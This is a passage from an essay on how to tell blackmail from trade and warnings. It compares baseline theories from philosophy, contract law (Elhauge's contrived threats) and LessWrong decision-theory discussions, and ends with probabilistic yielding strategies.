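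Under this rule, the default can also be what usually happens. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20. Today he will sell it only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. Let us suppose that, morally, he should not supply the drug at all. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to getting no drug, so the usual arrangement is the default and the supplier is making a threat.

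In effect, Nozick uses whichever of the two baselines is better for the target. One advantage is that an owner cannot turn his threats into offers by being cruel every day, because the moral baseline does not fall when he behaves worse.

But according to the handout, Frankfurt used the case of a merchant who raises his prices to argue against any baseline drawn from the expected course of events. The merchant's customers are worse off than they were, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. They expected the old price and prefer it, and he presumably has no duty to sell to them at all, so Nozick's rule seems to make him a threatener for the same reason it makes the drug supplier one. Someone who wants to condemn only the supplier could appeal to the addict's desperation, but then the two cases would differ because of the desperation and not the default.

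Nozick let the target's preferences decide the matter when the two baselines differ. Michael Gorr thought they should count just as much when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can want almost anything. Customers would like free electricity, and workers would like their wages without the work. If such wishes set the baseline, an electricity company coerces people when it cuts them off for not paying. Gorr accepted some odd results. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, if Jones disapproved of Smith watching television and Smith offered to stop for a fee, Gorr would count the offer as coercion.

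A default based on the target's wishes would be especially bad for an agent that intends to refuse all blackmail. The buyer of the £9 object would prefer to get it for £9. If her preference set the default, she would count any higher price as blackmail, refuse to pay it, and buy very little.

### What others owe the target

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer made the baseline explicitly moral. His test for coercion has two parts. The threatener must propose that, if the target refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. She must also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

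His baseline sensibly classifies several of the earlier problem cases. Nobody may beat the slave, so a proposal to beat him unless he complies is a threat. The electricity company may cut off people who don't pay, and a state may prosecute a thief, so threatening to do either takes away nothing that others owe them. The drowning man's rescuer makes a threat if he has a duty to rescue, and an offer if he has none.

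The second part of the test doesn't help the Countess, because a rule for refusing cannot apply only when she has no reasonable choice but to pay. The condition makes sense for Wertheimer's question, which was when pressure excuses what people do under it. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to trample a man's flowers unless he kills a person. The threat is wrong, but the man has no excuse for giving in.

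Even the first part misses some cases of blackmail. The Baron may have a right to talk about his own past. If he owes the Countess no silence, exposure does not leave her with less than others owe her, so on this account he is offering to sell her his silence. Some moral accounts therefore add, as Kiener reports, that a threat to do something permissible can still be illegitimate if the threatener connects the act improperly with his demand. For example, someone might threaten to report a man's crimes to the police unless the man joins a clinical trial. This addition gives the verdict most people want, but it relies on a judgement about the demand itself, because the default no longer explains what is wrong.

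Critics also say that moral definitions are circular. People often say that a robber did wrong because he coerced someone, but this explains nothing if his proposal counts as coercion only because it was wrong. The critics add that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman even if she is right to do so. Defenders answer that without a moral judgement we cannot distinguish an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" from one who says "do your job or I will fire you".

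A more direct reply to the charge of circularity is that the moral judgement can concern the threatened act alone. Shooting a passer-by wrongs her whether or not anyone has asked for her wallet, so one can first establish that the act is wrong and then use this to classify the demand. This reply works for robbers, but not for the Baron if his only fault is connecting a permissible act with a demand for money.

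Wertheimer's baseline avoids the circularity that would matter most to the Countess, since "he owes me silence" does not mean "I should refuse to pay". In practice, though, she would need a theory of what people owe each other before she could answer the Baron, and he may have a different theory. Armstrong notes that, depending on the default, many boycotts during the civil rights movement would count as extortion. A business that expected its customers to keep coming could say they were threatening it, and the customers could answer that they owed it nothing while it mistreated them.

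According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer let the choice of baseline depend on what was at issue. For someone choosing which demands to refuse, the issue is whether refusing would discourage such demands. This suggests a default that none of these tests uses, namely what the threatener would have done if he had known that demands could not work.

### How people fight over the default

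Parties to a real dispute can disagree sharply about what the default is, as Armstrong's example from the Cuban missile crisis shows. To the Americans, the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union was recklessly violating it. To the Soviet government, the default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Each could therefore see the other as the one making threats. Armstrong says that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were approaching it, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Practically nothing could count as blackmail after that, because almost any demand left both sides better off than a war would. In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he describes the Cold War as a contest with no clear default, which neither superpower could leave.

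Armstrong's example of a pay cut has the same form. The union says the company has a long-standing policy of decent pay, and that management is breaking it. Management says the company's normal condition is to make a profit, and that pay should be expected to fall in a declining industry. After some bargaining, the two sides agree on the outline of a deal. Armstrong asks whether this outline is now the default for further talks. If it is, the side that next tries to reopen the subject will look like the threatener, so both have a reason to be careful about what they provisionally accept.

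Some negotiators try to lower the default without appearing to threaten anyone. One says that he is happy with the terms, but that he may not be able to control his army once it arrives. Another says that his president is crazy and needs some sort of concession. Each presents himself as helping the target avoid a disaster that would otherwise happen by itself, much as the engineer does with the landslide. But someone on the negotiator's side sent the army. If the target takes the situation before the army marched as the default, there are no soldiers in the city, and the negotiator is asking for a concession in return for limiting a danger that his own side created.

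In Armstrong's strangest case, two people are negotiating to trade water for food, and both will die if they fail to agree. If death is the default, the one with the water can demand nearly all the food and still be making an offer, provided he leaves the other enough to survive. If the default is a trade that keeps both alive, refusing to trade is a threat to kill. But neither wants to die, so they will almost certainly reach some agreement, and Armstrong wonders whether a situation that will never realistically happen can be a default.

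This would not be an obstacle in bargaining theory, where the disagreement point is the payoffs that both parties receive if they make no deal, whether or not anyone expects that outcome. In his 2013 comments, Armstrong treats the default and the disagreement point as the same, but for blackmail they can differ. Once the Baron has bound himself, the result of making no deal is exposure, with payoffs of (-100, -100). If that were also the default, he would be offering the Countess a gain of 90, and by that definition nobody would ever succeed at blackmail. A threatener who can commit himself chooses the disagreement point, so a definition of blackmail needs a default that he does not control.

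Armstrong thinks that norms often create the default, and that extortion is clearest when the threatener also violates a norm or somebody's trust. In his view, picking a default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations and behaviour once they know what it is. This is plausible for prices. If everyone in a market knows that the first price is only an opening bid, a high one alarms nobody, and a market with fixed prices works too.

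Using an agreed default is harder to accept when that default already includes the harm. Suppose a gang has collected money from every shop on a street each Friday for twenty years, and has smashed the windows of anyone who didn't pay. The shopkeepers know this and have allowed for it in their prices. If they take the Friday payment as their default, the gang is demanding nothing extra, so a shopkeeper who refuses only blackmail will keep paying.

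## Would it have been done anyway?

The gang smashes windows on Fridays because it expects shopkeepers to pay. If it had believed from the start that none of them ever would, it would not have smashed any windows. We can use what the gang would have done under that belief as the default. This has the advantage that a threatener cannot change the default by making his threats a habit.

The test that uses this default has four steps:

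1. Go back to before the threatener prepared anything, and list what he could have done.
2. Replace his belief about the target with the belief that she will refuse whatever he says or does.
3. Work out which plan would then have been best for him.
4. See whether that plan includes the threatened act. If it does, he is giving a warning or making an ordinary offer. If it doesn't, he is blackmailing her.

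A threatener normally picks the plan *x* that maximises *U*(*x*, *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) is the reply he expects to *x*. To apply the test, we replace *r*(*x*) with a fixed reply *r₀* and find the best plan again.

If the Baron believes that the Countess will never pay for the letters, he would lose 100 and gain nothing by revealing the affair. He would stay silent, so his demand is blackmail. If he believes that she will never pay for the vase, he keeps it, since it is worth 5 to him. Keeping it is all he "threatened" to do, so his offer to sell it is an ordinary one.

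The test also gives clear answers in several cases that troubled the earlier definitions.

| Case | What the threatener would do if sure of a refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Baron who deposits 150 to bind himself | make no deposit and stay silent | blackmail |
| Blackmailer with an unstoppable program | never start it | blackmail |
| Robber in the isolated house | not break in, if she came only for what he would hand over | blackmail |
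| Engineer and the landslide | stay at home while the house is lost | offer |
| Baron with a real tabloid offer | sell to the tabloid | warning |
| Baron with a sham tabloid contract | sign nothing | blackmail |
| Owner who beats his slave every morning | beat him as usual | offer |

The last verdict is hard to like, but it is useful for choosing a policy. The owner was beating the slave before he had any demand to make, so a slave known to refuse such proposals would have been beaten anyway.

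### Versions of the test

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, the commenter MBlume suggested working out what the other player would do if he did not see his target as "an agent capable of responding to incentives", and thought this might be what people mean by the default. MBlume tried the test on a bystander who will pull a child out of a pond only for $1,000. A decent bystander would save the child anyway if he thought nobody could be induced to pay, so his demand is blackmail, whereas a being that cared only about making paperclips would let the child drown, so its demand is trade. It seems odd that the decent bystander is the blackmailer, but he is also the one who would rescue the child for nothing if his demand were refused.

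Yudkowsky used a similar test in 2013, in a reply to *Duller blackmail definitions*. Armstrong had tried to make blackmail look harmless by having the blackmailer ask only for an evening's conversation in exchange for the letters. Yudkowsky answered that this was still blackmail, because a blackmailer who would be worse off for publishing the letters "would not bother" if the target ignored such threats.

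The leading comment on Armstrong's 2016 decision tree proposed defining the default as what would happen if the trader or extortionist did not think trade or extortion was possible. On this view, norms matter mainly because they affect what people would do in that case. One reply agreed that this was a good definition but warned that it could be hard to evaluate honestly.

These versions can give different results. Suppose the Baron has letters from twenty other lovers, who will each pay him 10 if he makes an example of the Countess and nothing if he doesn't. Even if he knew she would never pay, he would spend 100 to ruin her, because he would then collect 200 from the others. So if we imagine only that the Countess ignores threats, his letter to her counts as a warning. The 2016 version gives the better result here, because a Baron who thought extortion impossible would have no reason to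 make an example of anyone.

### Contrived threats

The most developed version of this test comes from contract law, where courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that one party obtained by threatening something lawful. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had threats been impossible, and calls it an uncontrived warning if the act would have happened anyway.

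Suppose a supplier has agreed to deliver parts for $100, but now says she will break the contract unless the buyer pays $120. The parts are worth $200 to him. A breach would cost her $15 and leave him with no gain.

| Gain in dollars | Original contract | Higher price | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, if the parts cost her $80 | 20 | 40 | -15 |
| Supplier, if the parts cost her $130 | -30 | -10 | -15 |
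| Buyer | 100 | 80 | 0 |

If the parts cost her $80 and she could not make the demand, she would deliver as agreed, because she would gain 20 by keeping the contract and lose 15 by breaking it. Her threat is therefore contrived. If they cost her $130, she would rather lose 15 by breaking the contract than 30 by keeping it, so she is giving a warning. The buyer's payoffs are the same in both cases, but a rule against such demands would raise his gain from 80 to 100 in the first case and reduce it from 80 to 0 in the second.

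Elhauge argues that banning contrived threats also benefits the people who might make them. A buyer who expects such demands will offer worse terms at the start and rely less on the contract, which costs the supplier too. He then considers what a contrived threat can achieve:

- It may force through a change that costs the buyer more than it gains the supplier, which lowers their joint gain.
- It may force through a change that raises their joint gain, but then the supplier didn't need a threat. If she would save $30 by delivering a week late, and the delay would cost the buyer $10, she could offer him $20 to accept it.
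- It may fail. Then either she carries it out and both lose, or she backs down after a pointless quarrel.

The argument is persuasive when applied to people who make contracts with each other, since they can allow for future threats in the price. It applies less to the Baron and the Countess, who had no contract. In their case, the harm is her payment and whatever effort he wastes collecting and documenting secrets just so he can sell his silence.

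A contrived threat can be credible. Elhauge's supplier typically withholds delivery one day at a time. Each day she expects the buyer to give in rather than lose another day, so continuing is in her interest, even though withholding delivery permanently would not be. Elhauge notes that a loan shark can work the same way, injuring one finger at a time. He also criticises Schelling for judging a threatener's interests just before the threat, when the threatener may already have committed himself to carrying it out.

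Elhauge and Nozick disagree about harmful acts that are immoral but would happen anyway. Nozick counted the slave owner's proposal as a threat. Elhauge's general reply is that forbidding such warnings does not prevent the immoral act, and only removes the chance to avert it by meeting the demand. If the penalty for the act is too low, he would raise the penalty.

He divides blackmail over secrets in the same way. If a blackmailer would gain nothing significant by publishing, the threat is probably contrived and harms the victim without telling the public anything. An investigative reporter who would have published anyway is giving a warning, and a payment for silence leaves both the reporter and the person paying better off. The law may still forbid the deal because readers lose the information, especially if it concerns a crime. This helps explain why people call the Baron who has a tabloid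 offer a blackmailer, even though the Countess should buy his letters.

### Trees, lawsuits and strikes

Seidenfeld and Mungan had already proposed a closely related test in *Duress as Rent-Seeking*. Under their test, a threat is wrongful when its motive is rent-seeking, which means trying to take wealth from others rather than create it. Bayern (2015), in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, criticised the test with the example of a man who tells his neighbour that he will plant trees in his front yard. The neighbour can make a valid contract to pay him not to plant them if the man likes trees, but the contract is void if the man wants only the neighbour's money. A court has no reliable way to find out how much the man likes trees, because he can always say that he does.

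Bayern adds that the man would pass the test if he enjoyed his neighbour's suffering. In a more complicated example, an environmentalist wants to close a dry cleaner that uses a toxic solvent. She tells the owner that unless he sells her the business for $50,000, which is below the market rate, she will open a cheaper shop across the street and run it without profit until his closes. She may be threatening to lose money to get a bargain, or she may be describing what she would gladly do anyway.

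Elhauge's version needs only a prediction of what the threatener would have done, not a separate finding about her purpose. In practice, most of the evidence for that prediction concerns her motives. Elhauge accepts that anger and spite are easy to fake, and thinks courts are right to demand an objective reason or a concrete benefit, even though this will void some agreements that came from honest warnings. His defence of confidential settlements fits awkwardly with this, since it relies partly on litigants disliking each other enough to disclose what they know. Erring towards suspicion may be sensible for a court, but a target who mistakenly rejects an honest warning suffers the threatened act.

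Other objections would remain even if everyone's motives were public. Bayern describes a person with a good legal claim that would cost more to pursue than it could recover. For example, someone owed $5,000 might have to spend $8,000 on the case. If no settlement were possible, he would not sue, so his threat to sue is contrived. A debtor who refused all contrived demands would therefore refuse to pay a genuine debt. Bayern also points out that the test would rule out every strike threat, since workers strike to influence their employer.

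### The Baron buys a sandal

Armstrong uses a comic story to show how much ordinary commerce looks like blackmail under such a definition. The Countess owns the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is almost worthless without the right one. The Baron has no use for either sandal, but he tries to get the right one to sell to her. He keeps changing his plan, and nearly every step would count as blackmail.

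| What the Baron does | What he would do if sure she would never pay | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out to buy the sandal from a shop | leave it there | the chance to buy it herself |
| Cancels its donation to charity | let it go | a chance to get it from the charity |
| Has the god Hephaestus make another | order nothing | the chance to order one while the god is busy |
| Binds himself to accept no less than 20 silver pieces | not bind himself | the chance of a lower price |

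The Baron's minimum price of 20 silver pieces is the strangest case. When he sets it, he thinks the sandal has cost him 19.98, which would leave a profit of 0.02. He then remembers the nights with the Countess that he missed while pursuing the sandal, and puts the true cost at 200 or more. He can't recover that cost by keeping a sandal he doesn't want, so he would be better off accepting any price. His refusal to go below 20, which is at most a tenth of the cost, therefore makes sense only as a way to influence the Countess.

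Finally, the Baron feels ashamed, considers giving her the sandal, and decides against it. Armstrong asks whether this decision is also blackmail. Under the test, it is blackmail if the Baron would have given her the sandal had he been sure that she would never pay.

Elhauge uses salvage to distinguish contrived threats from warnings. In 1849 three whaling ships found a fourth stranded in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil for very little. The United States Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Salvage law set a default rate at which taking the oil was still highly profitable, so the three ships would have taken it at that rate if they could not have demanded more. Elhauge therefore calls their threat to leave the oil behind contrived. But suppose that rescuers search the seas for a living and the default rate does not cover their costs. Without the power to charge more,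 they would not have been there, so their demand for more is a warning.

The Baron could say the same about the sandal he commissioned. If he had been unable to charge for it, he would not have ordered it, and it would not exist. This defence is weaker than the rescuers', because without his order the Countess could have gone to Hephaestus herself. It does not apply to the sandal in the shop, which would have been there whether or not he wanted it.

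A ticket tout is in much the same position as the Baron outside the shop. He buys concert tickets that fans would have bought at the box office, only because he expects them to pay him more. If he believed that one particular fan would never pay, he would still buy the tickets and sell them to others, so his demand to her passes the test. But it fails if we imagine him believing that nobody would pay, because he would then leave the tickets at the box office. Imagining that nobody can be influenced gave the right answer when the Baron made an example of the Countess, but here it classifies an ordinary speculator as a blackmailer.

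Some pricing fails the test however one applies it. In the 2010 discussion, a commenter mentioned nineteenth-century railways that put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages to encourage passengers to pay for second class. A railway that thought its passengers would buy the same tickets regardless would have had no reason to make the benches worse. Many people resent such pricing, so the test may be detecting a feature that the pricing shares with blackmail. But a passenger who refuses on principle to buy a second-class ticket still has to sit on the uncomfortable bench.

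Elhauge admits that the test doesn't help when there is one buyer and one seller. Any price above the seller's minimum depends on a contrived threat by the seller, and any price below the buyer's maximum depends on a contrived threat by the buyer. He would enforce these contracts anyway, since both parties gain from them. For the object worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer, every price between those figures is contrived on both sides, so two people who refused all contrived demands could never agree on a price.

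Yudkowsky treated hard bargaining as a separate problem. Armstrong had imagined someone who has a cure that could save a dying civilisation and binds himself to reject any offer below 99.9% of what the civilisation is worth. Yudkowsky called this a problem of dividing the gains from trade, for which nobody has a general solution, and said it might or might not be the same problem as blackmail. Armstrong replied that he had not seen a theory that clearly separated the two. If both parties could have built many things the other would want or fear, he did not see where aggressive negotiation ended and division of the gains began.

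### Bandits and rocks

Even where the test seems to give sensible answers, it relies on a target who cannot be influenced, and it is not obvious how such a person would behave. In the 2010 discussion, Will Sawin objected that an agent who does not respond to incentives is not well defined, and asked whether it might respond to a random number generator, or to pie. Nesov asked which behaviour counted as not responding, since a person might give away $1,000 by default. Similarly, a bare rock and a rock with $1,000 taped to it are both impossible to influence, but someone could get $1,000 from the second.

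The choice of rock can change the verdict. Suppose bandits demand half of a village's wheat and say that they will otherwise attack. The whole harvest is worth 100 to them and a fight would cost them 70. (These numbers are invented, but the bandits come from a later forum discussion.)

| What the bandits believe | Gain if they go home | Gain if they attack | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmers will never hand over any wheat | 0 | 100 - 70 = 30 | attack |
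| The farmers will leave half at the gate whatever happens | 50 | 100 - 70 = 30 | take the half and go home |

The bandits' demand is a warning in the first row, where they would attack anyway, and blackmail in the second, where they would not. We could instead imagine a target who always refuses, since refusal is what the target is considering, but the classification would then depend on how the farmers refuse. If they would burn the wheat as soon as the bandits attacked, the bandits would gain nothing by attacking and lose 70, so the demand would be blackmail again.

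Elhauge's version leaves the farmers as they are and removes the bandits' ability to make threats, so we don't have to imagine a different target. But it needs a broad definition of making a threat, because a gang can threaten without speaking, by smashing one shop's windows and waiting for the other shops to leave money outside. To remove that influence, we would have to imagine shopkeepers who infer nothing from the broken windows, which is close to imagining a different target, such as a rock.

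One participant in the forum discussion understood Yudkowsky's technical sense of "threat" to exclude a demand for half the wheat from bandits who would otherwise kill the farmers and take it all. The participant objected that bandits would then always act as if they were willing to attack, so the farmers would have to guess which bandits meant it. That makes the policy much more complicated than "don't give in to threats".

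Suppose some gangs would lose 120 in a fight and so would never attack. If the farmers lose 200 in wheat and lives when they refuse a serious gang, and 50 when they pay, they should pay when the chance that a gang is serious is above 50/200, or one in four. If they follow this rule, bluffing gangs can profit from making threats until there are three of them for every serious gang.

### Motives made for the purpose

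A threatener can also make the test harder to apply by becoming someone who really would carry out the harm anyway. MBlume noticed that the test rewards people for becoming slightly sadistic, because their threats then look like offers. A Baron who had trained himself to enjoy the Countess's disgrace would expose her even if she could not be influenced. MBlume's answer was that the Baron would not have trained himself this way unless he thought targets respond to incentives. If we apply the test from before the training, the demand counts as blackmail again.

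Elhauge makes the same point about anger. People may work themselves up because anger makes their threats believable, and he would treat that anger as contrived too. He also describes a loan shark who found it profitable to become the kind of person who punishes people who don't pay. This disposition is now so strong that he kills one of them in secret, even though a secret killing brings him no profit and cannot help his reputation.

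A threatener can also pass the evidence to someone who already has a motive to release it. One commenter described a plot from the television series *24*, in which a president's former wife knows about a cover-up that would damage him. She cannot credibly threaten to reveal it because she would be in even worse trouble than he would. So she sells crucial evidence to the candidate running against him, who says he will release it unless the president withdraws. Releasing it would help the candidate win, so his statement is a warning rather than a threat.

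Another commenter worked out what would happen if everyone knew that the president would refuse. The candidate would still want the evidence and be willing to release it, but the former wife would foresee that its release would put her in prison, so she would not sell it. The sale therefore depended on her expecting the president to give in, which someone who tests only the candidate's demand will miss.

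In the previous two cases, somebody made a decision with the target's response in mind. The discussion of Armstrong's 2016 post includes a case where nobody needs to. A photographer who follows an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures is a blackmailer. One who catches them by accident while photographing other people might charge a reasonable fee for suppressing the picture. Now suppose photographers choose where to work without thinking about affairs, but only those who happen to work where lovers meet can make a living. The others change jobs, so eventually only the photographers in those places are left.

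Each photographer can honestly say that he did not choose the spot because couples would pay. If he believed that couples wouldn't pay, and nothing else were different, he would still work there and take the same pictures. If couples had never paid, he would have gone out of business with the rest. The second comparison matters more to couples, because fewer photographers would work near them if couples generally refused to pay. But it no longer tests the threatener's reasons, since those are innocent.

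### How far back to go

Tracing a motive to its origin solves the problem of the self-taught sadist, but we have to decide how far back to go. If we stop at the threatener's own decisions, the photographers are innocent, and so is a Baron whose father raised him to be vindictive so that people would give in to the family. If we include upbringing and selection, we may have to include human nature. People may be vengeful partly because their ancestors' anger won concessions, in which case even sincere hatred comes partly from successful threats.

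One could trace a motive back until it no longer depends on targets giving in. The tabloid's offer for the Baron's letters would then be an acceptable place to stop, since the money comes from readers and would be there even if no victim had ever paid for silence. The candidate's wish to win the election would also be an acceptable stopping point, but the sale that gave him the evidence would not.

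This rule still goes too far back to be useful to the Countess. The Baron who hates her so much that disgracing them both would be worth 5 to him may have inherited his spite from ancestors who profited from it. The rule would then count his demand for 10 as blackmail because of how the spite originated. But nothing the Countess does can change what happened to his ancestors. If he knows that she will refuse, he will expose her and gain his 5, and she will lose 100. She is better off being someone who pays him, unless her refusal would discourage other people from threatening her.

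## Would the target gain by being known to refuse?

The hateful Baron's view of the Countess matters to her, but his ancestry doesn't. She can compare how he would treat her if he knew she always refused with how he would treat her if he knew she always paid. The commenter who redefined the default in response to Armstrong's 2016 decision tree began with this comparison, writing that the target is better off being known as unwilling to respond in extortion, and as willing in trade.

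The table applies the comparison to cases from earlier sections. The figures are the target's payoffs, counted from before the other party did anything.

| Case | Known to refuse | Known to accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron's letters | 0 | -10 | blackmail |
| Baron's vase, priced at 10 | 0 | 90 | trade |
| Thief who steals a vase only to sell it back for £50 | 0 | -50 | blackmail |
| Baron who would gain 5 by exposing her | -100 | -10 | not blackmail |
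| Bandits who would attack anyway | -200 | -50 | not blackmail |

This test avoids some of the problems with the other definitions. It doesn't require deciding whether the thief's negotiation began on Sunday or Monday, because a known refuser would never have lost the vase. It also doesn't require tracing the origins of the hateful Baron's spite or imagining a rock in place of the farmers. The bandits respond to the farmers' policy of burning the wheat if attacked, and the farmers can work out what that policy would bring them.

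The figures for a target who accepts may be too favourable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make threats. This strengthens the case for refusing the Baron but doesn't change the verdict.

The test is harder to apply when the answer depends on who refuses. The railway would have kept its uncomfortable benches if only one passenger had refused, but would have changed them if all the passengers had. Its pricing therefore counts as blackmail when the target is the passengers as a group, but as trade when the target is a single passenger.

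Another participant in the 2016 discussion suggested asking whether the target would regret having met the other party. People are glad to have met a trader who sells them something they need, and sorry to have met an extortionist. An insurer can describe a fire vividly without starting one, but a protection racket has to burn some buildings, or at least be able to. This test is similar to asking whether the target would gain by being known to refuse, but it gives a different answer when the Baron has a real tabloid offer. The Countess regrets knowing him, yet she does better if she is known to buy. Asking about her reputation is more useful, because she can't choose whom she has met.

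The test is also compatible with Schwarz's view that a target should sometimes pay once the letter has come. He can agree that the Countess would have done better if she had been known to refuse, call the demand blackmail for that reason, and still say that she should pay.

### Which refusal?

Oscar Cunningham proposed a version of the test in 2013, in the comments under Armstrong's *Duller blackmail definitions*. He defined one party's commitment as blackmail if it makes the other wish she had told him earlier that she was committed to refusing what he wants if he made such a commitment. The Baron's letter fits, since the Countess would be 10 better off if he had known in time that she would not pay. Armstrong replied that this was the problem, because the definition covered every example he had come up with.

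In one of those examples, an object is worth £9 to the seller and £1,000 to the buyer. Suppose the seller charges the most he thinks the buyer will pay, as when he holds out for £990.

| What the seller knows about the buyer | Price | Her gain |
|---|---|---|
| She will pay £990 | £990 | £10 |
| She refuses anything above £504.50 | £504.50 | £495.50 |
| She refuses anything above £19 | £19 | £981 |
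| She refuses every price | no sale | 0 |

A buyer who pays £990 does better than one who refuses every price, so by that comparison the sale is a trade. But she does much worse than one who refuses only high prices, so on Cunningham's definition it is blackmail. That definition would also make a seller who asked for £20 a blackmailer, because the buyer would wish she had committed herself to paying no more than £19.

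We could repair the definition by considering only a buyer who refuses every price. The £990 sale then counts as a trade, and the letters still count as blackmail. But an agent that used this test to decide what to refuse would accept any deal that left it slightly better off, and sellers who knew this would charge it £999. The test would also classify a racketeer's offer as a trade if he offered to buy a shop for more than it was worth and threatened to burn it down otherwise. The owner does better if he is known to accept, so the threat doesn't change the result.

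The meaning of "refusing everything" is also less obvious for the Countess than it looks. Suppose the Baron could sell her a painting for 100 but holds out for 110. The payoffs are the same as with the letters, with 100 added to each. If she refuses the painting at any price, both of them get 0. The matching outcome with the letters is that the affair comes out and both get -100. To refuse every deal in that sense, she would have to turn down the Baron's silence even as a gift. Very few people think of free silence as a deal, because they already take it as the default.

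Refusing only high prices has a different drawback, because sellers can likewise refuse low ones. Yudkowsky discussed this when Armstrong raised the example of the cure that could save a civilisation. A buyer could bind herself to pay no more than 10% of what the civilisation is worth, and prove it to the seller. A seller who follows causal decision theory can't undo her commitment, so he sells at 10%. But if he has already bound himself to accept no less than 99.9%, there is no sale and the civilisation dies. Yudkowsky thought that if both sides could recognise an even split as fair, each should probably refuse anything noticeably worse for itself. The buyer then needs to know what a fair price is before she can tell which refusals would help her.

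### The letters as an ultimatum

Cunningham soon came to the same view. He added to his comment that the problem was how to divide the gains from trade, so he recast the letters as a trade with publication as the baseline. If secrecy is worth £*M* to the threatener and £*N* to the target, they have £(*M* + *N*) to divide, just as the buyer and seller of the £9 object have £991.

Cunningham thought that the letters feel more like blackmail because they have an obvious division, in which the threatener destroys the letters and asks for nothing, leaving the threatener with £*M* and the target with £*N*. He called this a Schelling point, an outcome that people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. A target who always insists on her fair share will insist on £*N*, and so will refuse to pay.

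Another commenter, wedrifid, compared blackmail to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. He wrote that calling something blackmail is "what the decision to defect in an ultimatum game feels like from the inside", where defecting means rejecting the proposal. He described the definition as about two-thirds serious and admitted exceptions, since some people pay while calling the demand extortion. Vladimir Nesov found the definition satisfactory because it explained why the status quo had seemed relevant. On this account, people use the status quo to judge what is fair.

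The comparison with the ultimatum game works less well when we put in the numbers. The Baron and the Countess have 200 to divide, and his demand for 10 leaves him with 110 and her with 90. In an ultimatum game over £10, that would be a proposal to split the money £5.50 to £4.50. Few people would turn down £4.50 in that game, yet the Baron's demand is a standard case of blackmail.

The difficulty is clearer when the harms are unequal. Suppose, in a variant of the case, that the Baron would lose only 20 from exposure, while the Countess would still lose 100. His silence would save them 120 in total, and to split that evenly, she has to pay him 40, leaving each of them with a gain of 60. Someone who thinks an even split is fair should therefore consider 40 a reasonable price for his silence.

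Cunningham's division gives the Baron 20 and the Countess 100, so she pays nothing. But paying nothing seems natural only because she already had his silence. In a shop, it would mean the customer takes the goods for free, which nobody regards as the obvious arrangement. The idea of a fair share therefore still depends on a default. wedrifid more or less accepted this, since he thought some arbitrariness was inevitable, which made established norms invaluable.

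### Giving in some of the time

Suppose the Countess does know what is fair. She could refuse every demand that gives the other side more, but then an honest mistake about fairness would ruin the deal. Yudkowsky describes an alternative in a work of serial fiction in which schoolchildren play the ultimatum game with twelve sweets. If a child thinks 6:6 is fair and her partner proposes to keep 7 and give her 5, she should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The partner then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, so he gains nothing by proposing an unfair split. If he proposes 8:4, she should accept with a probability below 6/8, by a slightly larger margin. The teachers stress that this isn't retaliation, and a child whose offer is refused knows that the other child was only following the method.

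In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the method to threats. Let the threatener's payoff be *F* if the two deal fairly, *G* if the target yields, and -*L* if she refuses and he carries out the threat. If she yields with probability *q*, he expects *q* × *G* - (1 - *q*) × *L*. She wants this to be less than *F*, so

*q* < (*F* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*).

| Case | *F* | *G* | *L* | Yield with a probability below |
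|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to split 10 as 6 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6, or 83.3% |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 | 100 | 102/105, or 97.1% |
| The Countess's letters | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100/110, or 90.9% |

In the first case, a player who rejects every unfair split gets nothing when the proposer keeps 6 of the 10. If she instead accepts that split five times in six, she gets 4 × 5/6, or about 3.33 on average, and the proposer averages 5, the same as from an even split. With a 9:1 split, she can still accept just over half the time (5/9) without letting the proposer gain.

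Chicken is a game in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Samin's version, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve neither gains anything. Tossing a coin to decide who goes straight would give each an average of 2, which Samin takes as the fair result. If the other driver has committed himself to going straight, the target should swerve about 97% of the time. At exactly 97%, the committed driver expects 0.97 × 5 - 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than he would expect from the coin toss. The target loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if she never swerves.

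If the Countess pays 90% of the time, the Baron expects 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 100 = -1 from a threat and does better by leaving her alone. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 on average, which is nearly twice what she would lose by always paying but far less than the 100 that a strict refuser loses. As we saw earlier, strict refusal beats always paying only if the Baron threatens refusers less than one time in ten. By the same calculation, paying 90% of the time beats always paying if he threatens her less than 10/19 of the time, or a little over half.

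The improvement is greatest when the demand is small compared with the harm. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer wants $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000 if the program ran. The target can therefore pay with a probability of up to 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 999 times in 1,000, without making the threat profitable. A threat would then cost her about $2,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares's own agent always refuses, so she loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer has misjudged her.

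The formula also gives the same limit, 100/110, for the painting and the letters. It depends only on differences between the threatener's payoffs, so adding 100 to all of them doesn't change the limit. The Countess can therefore respond sensibly to both proposals without deciding which is blackmail, as long as she knows that the fair price is 100 for the painting and zero for silence.

### Where the rule doesn't apply

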